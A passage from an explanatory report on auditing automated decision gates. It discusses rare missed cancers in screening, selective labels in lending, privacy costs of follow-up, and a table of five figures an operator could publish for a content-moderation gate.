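Some errors are too rare for random audits to catch reliably. The screening programme in the earlier example clears 20,000 scans a year and misses three or four cancers that a radiologist would have found. If radiologists reread a random 5% of the cleared scans, they would find one such cancer about every six years. The programme would do better to match every cleared woman against a cancer registry, which is how the screening trials counted interval cancers. Registry matching also finds cancers that a radiologist would have missed, but it takes years.

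The nearest equivalent in lending is the credit bureau data that Blattner and Nelson used to track rejected mortgage applicants' other loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on other loans were highly correlated with mortgage defaults, which supports using defaults on other loans as a substitute when there is no mortgage to observe. But this method doesn't work for people whom every lender refuses, because they have no repayment record.

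Follow-up requires an organisation to keep and link data about people it turned away or sent home, who may not expect that. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that even storing refused applicants' data raises difficult privacy questions. A programme can limit the intrusion by having the registry match the records and return only totals, but it then cannot re-examine individual scans.

### What an operator should publish

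An outsider could judge most gates from five figures. The last column shows these figures for the thousand posts, assuming the operator has checked them all. "At most" marks the 95% upper limit on the error rate if the posts are a random sample of the platform's traffic.

| Figure | What it measures | The thousand posts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all cases decided without review | 86% |
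| Selective error, by score band and group | Errors among automated decisions, estimated from random audits | Removed: 5%, at most 12%. Let pass: 1%, at most 1.8% |
| Missed cases | Share of all bad cases that the whole process let pass | 8% |
| Reviewer reversal rate | Share of reviewed cases where the reviewer departed from the model's answer | 21% |
| Delay | Typical and longest waits for review, and the time before errors come to light | Depends on staffing |

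The reversal rate is ambiguous by itself. A rate near zero could mean either that the model is nearly always right and the review band is too wide, or that reviewers approve whatever they see. Publishing how many planted errors the reviewers caught would help distinguish these cases.

Lenders can't complete the second and third rows unless they have approved some people they would normally refuse. Without those loans, they should mark the error rate for refusals as unknown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misstate a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. A lender can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who would have repaid, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, but it needs the missing outcomes to compare error rates.

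Each figure also needs a sample size and the dates when the thresholds were in force. A lender's latest complete default rates may come from a gate it stopped using two years ago.
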